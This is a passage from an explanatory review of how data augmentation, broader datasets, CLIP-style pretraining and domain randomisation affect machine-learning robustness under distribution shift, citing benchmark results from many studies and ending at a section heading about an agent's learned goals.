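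Long chains of operations give plenty of variety but soon ruin the image. Mixing the chains in a weighted average that includes the original keeps it recognisable. On CIFAR-10-C, one network had an error of 26.9% with standard training. Random chains alone reduced this to 17.0%, mixing them reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the disagreement penalty reduced it to 11.2%. Averaged over four network designs, AugMix cut the error from 29.0% to 12.5%, while adversarial training cut it only to 27.2%. AugMix also improved accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs, lowering the error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C shrank from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points, which would help a system that abstains when its confidence is low.

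Mixup, an earlier method from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blends two different training examples and their answers:

*x̃* = λ*x*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*x*ⱼ and *ỹ* = λ*y*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*y*ⱼ,

where λ is now a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a cat and a dog become a ghostly double image whose right answer is 70% cat and 30% dog. Instead of assuming that the answer stays the same, mixup assumes that it changes in proportion to the blend. Developers need no list of harmless changes, so the method also works on speech and tables of figures. On CIFAR-10 it reduced one network's ordinary error from 5.6% to 4.2%. When a fifth of the training labels were wrong, it cut the final error from 16.6% to 6.4%, because blended examples are harder to memorise.

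Mixup improved robustness less than AugMix did, with an average error of 23.5% on CIFAR-10-C, nearly twice AugMix's. One likely reason is that every blend lies on a straight line between two training examples. Balestriero and colleagues found that new high-dimensional inputs almost never fall inside the region such lines can reach. Mixup therefore smooths a network's behaviour between its training examples but adds little coverage beyond them. The two methods also combine badly, since applying AugMix on top of mixup raised the error from 11.2% to 13.3%.

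### Which new corruptions a network can handle

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of whether training on one image distortion helps a network handle others. Copies of one network learned to sort photographs into 16 categories, each copy training on a different distortion. Each copy beat human observers on its own distortion, but the training rarely helped with others and sometimes made them harder. To humans, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise, which changes each pixel's brightness by a random amount. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise.

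Training on more distortions did not make networks robust to one they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both did well on everything they had trained on, but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise. Guessing would score 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

Augmenting training data with one kind of corruption can make a network worse at handling others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added random noise to CIFAR-10 training photographs. Accuracy under shot noise, a grainy effect, rose from 68% to 92%, but accuracy fell from 90% to 72% in simulated fog and from 82% to 57% at reduced contrast. Their explanation is that noise obscures fine patterns, which change from one pixel to the next, so a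 network trained on noisy images learns to rely on coarse patterns that extend across the image. Fog and low contrast change these coarse patterns more than the fine ones.

This explanation is incomplete. If it were complete, training on random noise with the same balance of coarse and fine patterns as fog should protect against fog. When Yin and colleagues tried this, accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. AutoAugment, a more varied set of transformations tuned only for ordinary accuracy, raised average accuracy on the corruptions from 77% to 86%, and accuracy fell on only one of them.

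Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all the corruptions but one. Accuracy on impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 54% to 90% even though the training data contained none. However, two other kinds of noise remained in the training data, and the test was easier than the 2018 one, which seemed to show the opposite. The 2018 test added uniform noise to images that had also been converted to grey and had their contrast greatly reduced.

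Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested whether similarity explains when training on one change helps with another. They took nine basic transformations and trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations. To measure similarity, they recorded how a change *t* moves photographs in a network's last internal layer:

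*f*(*t*) = average over photographs *x* of [*h*(*t*(*x*)) − *h*(*x*)],

where *h*(*x*) is the network's internal representation of *x*. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average *f* to the nearest of 100,000 alterations sampled from the method. They used the nearest alteration, not the average one, because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

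For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between the error and the distance from augmented to corrupted images was above 0.6. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a photograph creates an effect similar to motion blur. Networks trained on these overlaid images did better on motion blur, although they had never trained on blur, while training on colour changes did not help.

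A method can therefore do well on ImageNet-C because its alterations happen to resemble the test corruptions, even if researchers remove exact matches. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark from ten corruptions as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible, but about equally hard for a network with standard training. The last column of the table gives the share of each method's improvement that carried over to the second benchmark.

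| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar corruptions | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| Noise in random square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |

On ImageNet-C, noise patches performed as well as AugMix, but their benefit nearly vanished on the new corruptions. Methods that alter images in many different ways kept more of their benefit, presumably because one of the alterations is more likely to resemble a new corruption. Even so, AugMix's results were uneven. It cut the error on one new kind of noise from 68.6% to 43.2% but left the error on another corruption, "inverse sparkles", at about 76%. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back a set of dissimilar corruptions for testing, just as developers hold back test images.

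### From simulated corruptions to natural shifts

Tests on simulated changes, such as added fog, are useful only if they predict how networks cope with real changes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) examined this using several natural shifts. One dataset, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. A standard network misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs in these categories, but 63.9% of the renditions. AugMix reduced the error on renditions to 58.9%. Adding DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through a network with randomly altered parameters, reduced it to 53.2%. Pretraining the standard network on about ten times as much labelled data, without these methods, reduced the error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Methods that helped with simulated blur also helped with 1,000 naturally blurry photographs.

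The same methods barely helped when the location changed. A network trained to identify types of business from North American shopfronts had an error of 27.2% on new shopfronts from the same region and 56.7% on shopfronts in France. AugMix reduced the French error to 55.4%, while DeepAugment increased it to 59.1%. On photographs of clothing that varied in zoom, occlusion and other ways, augmentation raised scores only about as much as the gain in ordinary accuracy would predict. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method they tested helped with every shift.

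These results fit the similarity explanation. AugMix and DeepAugment distort textures and small details, which account for much of the difference between a photograph and a painting. French shopfronts differ from those in Ohio in architecture and design, and rotating or recolouring images of Ohio shops doesn't reproduce those differences.

Corruption benchmarks have since become harder to interpret. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web image collections already contain noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so a high score on ImageNet-C may only show that a model has trained on such pictures. They designed six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Most models did much worse than on ImageNet-C, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

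That reverses the human advantage Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018, and it weakens the claim that networks can handle only the distortions they have trained on. It does not show that augmentation was responsible, because the models also differed in size, design and training data. Li and colleagues also could not prove that the training data contained none of the distortions, though on a standard measure of distance the distortions were further from a large web collection than ImageNet-C was (about 70 against 40).

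### Images from generative models

Developers can use image generators to vary training data in ways that simple operations like rotation cannot, such as putting a cow on a beach. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) distinguishes between editing existing photographs and producing new ones from captions or category names. But the generator must draw the right object, and unless a prompt asks for something unusual, it will mostly reproduce the patterns in its own training data.

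Generated images are poor replacements for real ones in training. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) compared networks trained on images from 13 generators. A network trained on real ImageNet photographs classified 73.0% of real test photographs correctly. One trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early generator, scored 45.5%, and one trained on images from the much newer Qwen generator scored 9.9%. The Qwen-trained network scored 97.9% on new Qwen images, so it had learned its training distribution. The categories were apparently much easier to tell apart in Qwen's images than in real photographs.

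Mixing generated images with real ones works better. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, added generated images to the training data and repainted some of them in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Together with simpler operations, this gave 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a record at the time. Repainting made the images less realistic by the usual measure, yet the network did best on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, when 40 to 50% of the generated images were repainted. Siedel and colleagues suggest that repainting replaces the generator's unrealistic textures with arbitrary ones, so the network has to learn from shape.

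How much style transfer alters the training images probably matters. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared several augmentation methods on corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of visual style. Every method that produced some images close to the originals improved overall robustness, while a style-transfer method that produced none did not. Siedel and colleagues left some images unchanged and varied the strength of the style transfer.

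A generator can also pass on the biases in its data. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026), a paper on tabular data, argues that the more faithfully a generator imitates the original data, the more it may strengthen misleading correlations instead of filling gaps. For example, if nearly all the cows in a set of photos stand on grass, a faithful generator will produce more cows on grass. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) generated extra images only for the parts of ImageNet where the network's average loss was highest, about 65% of the data. Like group DRO, this approach cannot help with a group that is missing from the data.

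An image generator learns from its training images, so a simpler alternative is to search those images for relevant photographs and train on them directly. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) tested this with Stable Diffusion and the two-billion-image collection it was trained on. Real photographs from the collection matched or beat the generated images on every task, partly because the generated images got relevant details wrong. Newer generators may get more of those details right, but any comparison should still include real photographs.

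### Rewording prompts

Paraphrasing a text is the equivalent of slightly rotating an image. *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018) compares repeated paraphrasing to the children's game of passing a whispered sentence from player to player. The meaning may be lost over the whole chain even if each step keeps it. Varying the instructions around the data is safer. For example, to train a language model to recommend products, *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) varied the wording, format and length of the request and the layout of the customer's history, but kept the items and their order the same.

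*Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) tested models that identify what kind of data a table column contains. Models fine-tuned on one prompt often lost more than four percentage points when the prompt changed, and larger models had the same problem. Training with several prompts made the models more accurate and consistent. Training on a third of the data with three different prompts worked about as well as training on all the data with one.

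Some skills carry over to new wording without varied training prompts. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to draw random numbers from a stated distribution, always using the same prompt. For every model, the fine-tuned versions did better on their worst rewording of the prompt than the original did on its best. The smallest models struggled most when the same information came in a different data format. The value of prompt variation therefore depends on the task and the model, and developers can measure it with little effort before relying on it.

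Paraphrases can also be adversarial. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) searches for the small change to a model's internal representation of a prompt that does the most damage while roughly preserving the prompt's meaning, then trains the model to withstand it. This is close to Christiano's suggestion of altering a network's internal activity directly. The model's win rate on the worst of several paraphrases rose by 0.5 to 4 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, a modest gain for a method aimed at the worst case. Developers also use random variation when training agents, by randomising a simulator or adding definitions of unused tools to safety training.

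In all these cases, augmentation teaches a network to ignore changes that its developers thought of, along with others that resemble them. A developer who suspects that a network is using grass to detect cows can paste the cows onto other backgrounds. But knowing what the data lacks may not be enough. Sun and colleagues knew exactly what was missing from FourCastNet's training data, but no alteration can turn a weak cyclone into a Category 5 storm without changing the correct forecast, because stronger storms develop differently. The new forecast has to come from records of real storms or from a physical model that can simulate them.

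## Broader datasets

Developers can collect new examples when altering existing ones cannot supply what a dataset lacks. Broader data often raise accuracy on ordinary inputs too, and networks that do better on ordinary inputs usually do better on shifted ones. Researchers therefore have to subtract this general improvement to find out whether breadth gives extra protection against shift.

### Accuracy on the line

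Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. They focused mainly on natural shifts, in which nobody has altered the images. One of these is ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the original test set's procedure. People do about equally well on both sets, but all 78 standard networks did worse on the new one. When Taori and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy on the new photographs against its accuracy on the old ones, the points fell almost exactly on a line.

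They fitted the line on a stretched scale, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) for an accuracy of *a*, because accuracy cannot go above 100%. If β(*a*) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a network with ordinary accuracy *a*, then a network's effective robustness is

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data).

Suppose one network scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on shifted ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. If the line for standard networks passes through 60% ordinary and 47% shifted accuracy, and through 80% and 69%, it predicts shifted accuracy of 69% for the first network and 83% for the second. Their effective robustness is therefore +6 and −7 points. A developer who only wants the highest accuracy on shifted photographs should pick the second network, which is better by one point. The first is more interesting to researchers because something about it protects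 it from the usual loss.

Taori and colleagues also check whether a remedy raises accuracy on the shifted data, because effective robustness (ρ) can rise while that accuracy falls. A network that guesses at random loses no accuracy under shift, so mixing random guesses into a good network's answers can raise ρ while making the network worse. On a test using neighbouring video frames, the effective robustness of adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points, yet the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the same network without adversarial training.

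In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models and found similar lines for satellite images, wildlife photographs and several other kinds of data. Old methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers often fell on the same line as modern networks. Networks trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, containing between 1% and 80% of its photographs, often did too, so more data from the same distribution moved a network up the line but not above it.

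In the 2020 comparison, more diverse training data was the only remedy that raised networks above the line on several natural shifts, but the gains were small. Networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points. A large dataset did not guarantee even that gain. Of two networks trained with the same 300 million Google images, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was slightly below it.

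### Where the line misleads

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to their own result. In spotting tumours in tissue slides, networks that scored 95% at the hospitals in their training data scored between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% at a new hospital. Heavy data augmentation narrowed this range but did not eliminate it.

Networks with higher accuracy on ordinary data can even do worse under shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on some real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In such cases, developers who keep whichever network scores best on ordinary data would discard the most robust ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal. A network may use the irrelevant features to fit the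 wrong labels, so that changes in those features affect its answers.

Averages can hide a reversal that affects most of the data. Suppose one network has higher ordinary accuracy than another. Under shift, it does 20 points better on a quarter of patients and 3 points worse on the rest. Its overall shifted accuracy is 2.75 points higher, so the pair seems to fit the usual pattern, even though the other network is more accurate for three quarters of patients.

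Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cases by training hundreds or thousands of networks per dataset. They then used a program to search the shifted test data for examples on which networks with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse. For chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset containing about three quarters of the images. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

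| Shifted test data | Share of the data in the subset |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 75% |
| Online comments concerning different demographic groups | 50% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 25% or 40%, depending on the hospital |
| Everyday objects from a different photo collection | 30% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 6% |

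A search for reversals tends to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on networks they had not used in the search. The chest X-ray result also held when the two groups of networks had different designs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the search was not just selecting hard images. On the tissue slides, every network did better than guessing even within the selected subset, so a negative correlation does not mean that the networks fail.

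Nobody had labelled these subsets in advance, so worst-group training could not have targeted them. In the X-ray data, where medical records were available, the selected patients were more likely to have certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. For most of the other datasets, Salaudeen and colleagues could not say reliably what the selected examples had in common. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the line appears on many benchmarks because they leave out the shifts that make shortcuts harmful.

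### What made CLIP robust

The best evidence for broad data comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. In training, CLIP had to pick which of 32,768 pieces of text belonged to a given image. To classify a photograph, a user supplies descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP finds the closest match. This is called zero-shot use because it requires no labelled examples of the task. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, reports that the network matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using its 1.28 million labelled training photographs, and closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones.

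Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs, while CLIP models lose about 6. If both score 75% on ImageNet, the ImageNet-trained network would score about 63% on the new photographs and the CLIP model about 69%, which gives CLIP about six points of effective robustness.

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, so its robustness had several possible causes. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five: the number of images, the kinds of images, the text used in training, the text descriptions used in testing, and the loss function. Fang and colleagues could rule out the number of images by itself because the earlier work had shown that more data from the same distribution only moves networks along the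 line.

To test the effect of text in training, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match these photographs to their text, as CLIP does, and another to predict the usual category labels. The two networks had roughly the same effective robustness, well below CLIP's. Starting the first network with CLIP's text encoder, already trained on OpenAI's full dataset, raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

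The researchers then did roughly the opposite, keeping a broader set of images while removing most of the text. They first trained a network, without text, to recognise altered copies of the same photograph, using about 15 million Flickr photographs from the YFCC-15M collection. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category, using that category as the label. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full collection with its text. The two models had similar effective robustness, although both were far less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP.

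Changing the test descriptions in more than a hundred ways gave no real gain. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing does. Networks trained only on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's also stayed close to the line. This left the kinds of images used in training as the main cause. Text mattered indirectly, because captions let OpenAI use a huge variety of images without paying people to label them. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) gives captions a larger role, so the dispute over text was not quite settled. But the YFCC experiment shows that a network can get much of the benefit without learning from full captions.

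Adding sources does not always help. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) found that mixing several sources of web images can make a model less robust than training on the best source alone. When the dataset's size is fixed, adding a source leaves fewer images from the others, and images that help with sketches may not help with photographs taken from unusual angles. Developers therefore have to choose sources with particular shifts in mind, as with augmentation.

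### Extrapolation or familiarity

Broad data could help a network learn features that still work on kinds of image it has never seen, or it could simply show the network more kinds of image. OpenAI's tests of CLIP gave some support to the second explanation. CLIP learned to read text in images fairly well, but it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, against 99.75% for people. OpenAI said that CLIP generalised poorly to images its training data did not cover.

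In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted images from LAION, a public web collection, into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings. They trained CLIP models on one kind or on mixtures of the two. When a model had trained on only one kind, its generalisation to the other fell to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet. Much of CLIP's success with drawings therefore came from having trained on drawings. That training explains less of CLIP's performance on ImageNetV2, which consists of ordinary photographs, so some of its robustness may have another source.

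Whether a network can extrapolate to drawings or has just seen many of them hardly matters to someone who only wants it to recognise drawings. The distinction is important for safety because having seen many kinds of input does not protect a network against a kind that its training data missed.

Standard benchmarks make it hard to tell whether a model generalises to unfamiliar data or has already seen similar data in training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the benchmarks' supposedly different domains were poorly separated on a measure of unfamiliarity. CLIP also did well on these domains without fine-tuning, possibly because its training data already included them.

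In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) therefore divided the test images by how closely a pretrained network's representation of each image matched its representation of the correct label. The network was an open version of CLIP. Images with a similarity of at least 0.21 counted as well matched. They discarded images below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and those above 0.4, which often had the correct label written in them.

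They then fine-tuned the network on some domains, such as photographs and paintings, and tested it on another, such as sketches. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets.

| Training after pretraining | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on other domains | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, a method that keeps the network close to its pretrained state | 84.7% | 57.1% |
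| Fine-tuning that included the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

All the methods for generalising to new domains did much worse on the poorly matched images, and the best combination of older methods reached 57.2%. In the worst case, identifying animals at a new camera location, CLIPood scored 19.9% on these images, while a network whose fine-tuning included that location scored 83.2%.

Part of the gap arises because the poorly matched images are harder. Many show the labelled object as a small part of a busy scene, and even a network trained on the test domain lost 15 points on them. But CLIPood lost 28 points, so difficulty does not explain the whole gap. Teterwak and colleagues counted an image as poorly matched if the pretrained network had not learned to connect it with its label, whether or not the network had seen similar images. Having a very similar image in the pretraining data predicted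 accuracy only weakly. The result is therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning rarely makes up for what the network did not learn in pretraining, but weaker evidence about images that were missing from pretraining altogether.

### Losing robustness in fine-tuning

The table also shows that the network did worse on new domains with ordinary fine-tuning than without it. Fang and colleagues cite Andreassen and colleagues, who found that effective robustness falls almost steadily as fine-tuning proceeds. The network becomes more accurate on the task's own data, but its accuracy on shifted data does not keep up.

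OpenAI saw a milder version of this when it fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven robustness tests did not rise. Higher ordinary accuracy usually predicts higher accuracy under distribution shift, so this was a loss of effective robustness. One likely reason is that the classifier again came to rely on features that are useful only in the narrower dataset, such as grass for recognising cows.

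Developers can keep some of the benefit of broad pretraining by limiting how far fine-tuning changes a network. CLIPood, for example, averages the fine-tuned parameters with the pretrained ones. On all the test images, including those the split left out, it scored 78.1%, compared with 71.5% for the pretrained network and 65.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Broad pretraining therefore does not guarantee a robust final system, and developers need to test robustness again after any narrower training.

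### More kinds of driving

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) studied broader training data for networks that steer a car in VISTA, a simulator built from recordings of real drives. They described driving conditions by five factors: rural or urban roads, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. Each test condition had 100 drives of less than seven seconds.

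A small network trained from scratch to drive on rural roads, on dry summer days with other cars, completed all its drives in those conditions. Its success rate fell to 63% when one factor changed and to 49% when three did. Another network used features from BLIP-2, a model pretrained on images and text from the web, and succeeded about 89% of the time with one change and 90% with three. However, BLIP-2 took more than two seconds to process each frame, which is too long for a moving car. A network using features from CLIP averaged 86% across the shifted conditions, and CLIP ran much faster than BLIP-2.

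Mallak and Maalouf then added a second training condition for the BLIP-2 network, the same rural setting at night, and a third, an urban setting by day. The tests were in dry summer conditions unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Test condition | One training condition | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, day, cars (in all three training sets) | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Urban, day, cars | 60.6% | 70.1% | (in training) |
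| Urban, day, animals | 63.6% | – | 87.5% |
| Urban, day, rain, cars | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Urban, day, rain, animals | 84.8% | 81.0% | 94.1% |
| Urban, night, animals | 86.0% | – | 86.8% |
| Rural, night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Rural, day, winter snow, cars | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

Adding urban roads to the training data greatly improved performance on other urban drives by day, including drives in rain, which none of the training sets contained. Performance fell by about five points in snow but did not fall in the original condition. Adding night driving had less predictable effects. It improved urban driving among cars on dry days but seemed to worsen rural driving at night among animals. With only 100 drives per condition, differences of five points could easily be chance, so the urban gains are much better established than the losses.

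The conditions covered by the training data could matter as much as the number of drives. Mallak and Maalouf report that the small network's average success under shift rose by 11.8 points, from 45.4% with 5 recorded drives to 57.2% with 14, but the 5 drives were from spring and the 14 from summer. Five summer drives gave 52.4%, so the gain from 5 to 14 drives within summer was 4.8 points. A single autumn drive gave 51.5%, more than the five spring drives.

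### Too many combinations to cover

The five driving factors have 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations, few enough to test one by one. Ten factors with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A dataset as large as CLIP's could include about 41 images of each if spread evenly, but real datasets have vast numbers of images of common scenes and few or none of rare combinations. An eleventh factor with five values would multiply the number of combinations by five.

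Broader training data can cover the possible combinations of conditions only if networks recombine what they learn. A network trained on city streets by day and country roads at night could then drive in a city at night. Ten factors with five values each produce nearly ten million combinations. If recombination worked perfectly, developers could start from one ordinary condition and change one factor at a time, which would take only 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 conditions.

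Networks can, to some extent, combine conditions they saw separately in training. FourCastNet forecast Category 5 storms in the Western Pacific after training on strong storms only from other oceans, though usually less well than the fully trained version. In the driving study, the network trained on three conditions handled urban rain much better than the one trained on a single rural condition. The closest test of the city-at-night example was less encouraging. With animals on urban roads at night, the network that had trained on urban roads and on night driving separately scored 86.8%, against 86.0% for the network that had trained on neither. The second network was already doing well, so the test left little room to show a benefit.

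Recombination can fail badly when the same values always appear together in the training data. The language models that learned each subject in its own sentence pattern did much worse when a fact came in another subject's pattern, even though they had seen both the fact and the pattern in training. CLIP models trained only on photographs had a different problem, because their training images included no drawings.

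A dataset can include every value of every factor and still prepare a network poorly for new combinations of them. With ten five-valued factors, five conditions are enough to include every value once, but every night scene might also be a snow scene, and a network could treat night and snow as one thing. Statisticians have long had designs that avoid this. One such design, with 50 conditions, includes every possible pair of values exactly twice, so no value of one factor predicts the value of another.

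Such a design also gives developers examples of pairs of changes that are harmful together. Mallak and Maalouf found that moving from rural to urban roads and moving from day to night each lowered success by about 31%, but doing both lowered it by only 29%. Moving from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered it by 81%. Fifty conditions would include every such pair but miss most combinations of three values, and some accidents happen only when three things go wrong at once.

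## Varied training environments and the goals agents learn

A simulator can produce unusual combinations of conditions far more easily than anyone can record them in the real world. This is especially useful for training agents, which are systems that choose one action after another. Agents often learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward and adjust their behaviour to increase it. A drone trained this way in real corridors would have to crash many times.

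### Making the real world one more variant

Domain randomisation varies a simulator's settings at random during training. Write λ for a list of settings, such as wall texture, lighting and friction, and *V*(θ; λ) for the total reward that an agent with parameters θ can expect under those settings. Training means

maximise, over θ, the average of *V*(θ; λ), over λ drawn at random from *P*,

where developers choose the distribution *P*. No single setting has to match reality. If the agent copes with a wide enough range of simulated corridors, a real corridor may be just one more variant.

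In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) used this method to teach a drone to avoid obstacles with one camera, without training it on real images. They built nine simulated corridors, covered the walls with random textures such as wood, carpet and stone, and varied the furniture, the lights and the camera's position. In one university building, the real drone flew about 27 metres per collision. In another, with narrower corridors and glossy walls, it flew about 14. A simpler controller, trained only to predict whether the next metre was clear, flew 12 metres per collision in the first building and 8 in the second.

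Sadeghi and Levine trained networks to mark the clear space in 620 real images of corridors. A network trained on nine corridors with random textures and lighting did better than one trained on the same corridors with fixed textures. It also beat a network trained on a realistic scan of one of the test buildings, but the scan had less varied layouts, so this result doesn't show that realism is useless.

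The drone could climb above a staircase, even though its training had included no stairs. But it crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway, because nothing in its training had resembled one.

Choosing the ranges by hand becomes harder as the number of settings grows. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this at OpenAI. A standard program worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the robot hand had to turn them without dropping it. Training started with a single simulated environment, based on measurements of the real robot, and then repeated four steps:

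1. Pick one setting at random and fix it at the top or bottom of its current range, drawing the others at random.
2. Measure how well the hand performs.
3. After enough trials at that end of the range, compare the average performance with two thresholds.
4. Widen the range at that end if the average is above the upper threshold, and narrow it if the average is below the lower one.

Suppose friction ranges from 0.9 to 1.1. If the hand does well enough at 1.1, the upper limit might rise to 1.12, and if it does badly, the limit might fall to 1.08. The environments get harder only as fast as the hand improves. Akkaya and colleagues varied many properties, including gravity, the size of objects and delays in the motors, and trained the network on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The network had a memory, and they found clear signs that it adjusted to the physics of whichever hand it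 was controlling.

Even with wide variation, training still needed an accurate simulator. The hand performed significantly better when its finger joints were modelled more accurately. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a similar result for four-legged robots, where randomising the physics was not enough to make walking carry over to the real robot. The researchers first had to improve their model of the robot's motors, and then randomised only what they were still unsure about. If every simulated variant contains the same error, widening the range of variation may never produce one that behaves like the real machine.

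*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how far the approach has come. Its robot arm learned only from simulated demonstrations. The full dataset has 1.7 million, made with more than 200,000 simulated indoor scenes. In 120 real trials of picking up and placing objects, the arm succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a leading model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. Better data does not explain the whole gap. When the researchers trained a model with the design of π0.5's predecessor on the simulated data, it scored 46.5%, and with so few trials its lead over π0.5 could be due to chance.

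The researchers also tested which kinds of variety helped the arm pick things up, and found that more demonstrations helped. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 50,000, more types of object helped in simulation but soon stopped helping in real-world tests, and more environments made little difference in either. Each real-world result came from 30 trials, so the researchers could have missed modest gains. They suggest that the pretrained vision system already handled new backgrounds, and that the shapes of objects and the ways of grasping them mattered more.

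### How many levels an agent needs

Researchers can use video games to measure how much variety an agent needs. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games. A program generates the levels at random, varying the layout, the artwork and where things appear. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, then tested them on new levels.

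In almost every game, agents trained on small sets of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised scores on the training levels. This is unusual, because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels helped agents learn to handle the harder ones.

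In one experiment, agents trained on levels that always came in the same order, as in many older video games, became competent at the first several levels. When the order was random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing general. A developer who looked only at training scores would have thought training was going well.

The new levels in these tests came from the same generator as the training levels, so the tests measured generalisation within the training distribution. Anything the generator never varies is the same in training and testing, so testing on more of its levels cannot show whether the agent depends on it.

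### The coin at the end of the level

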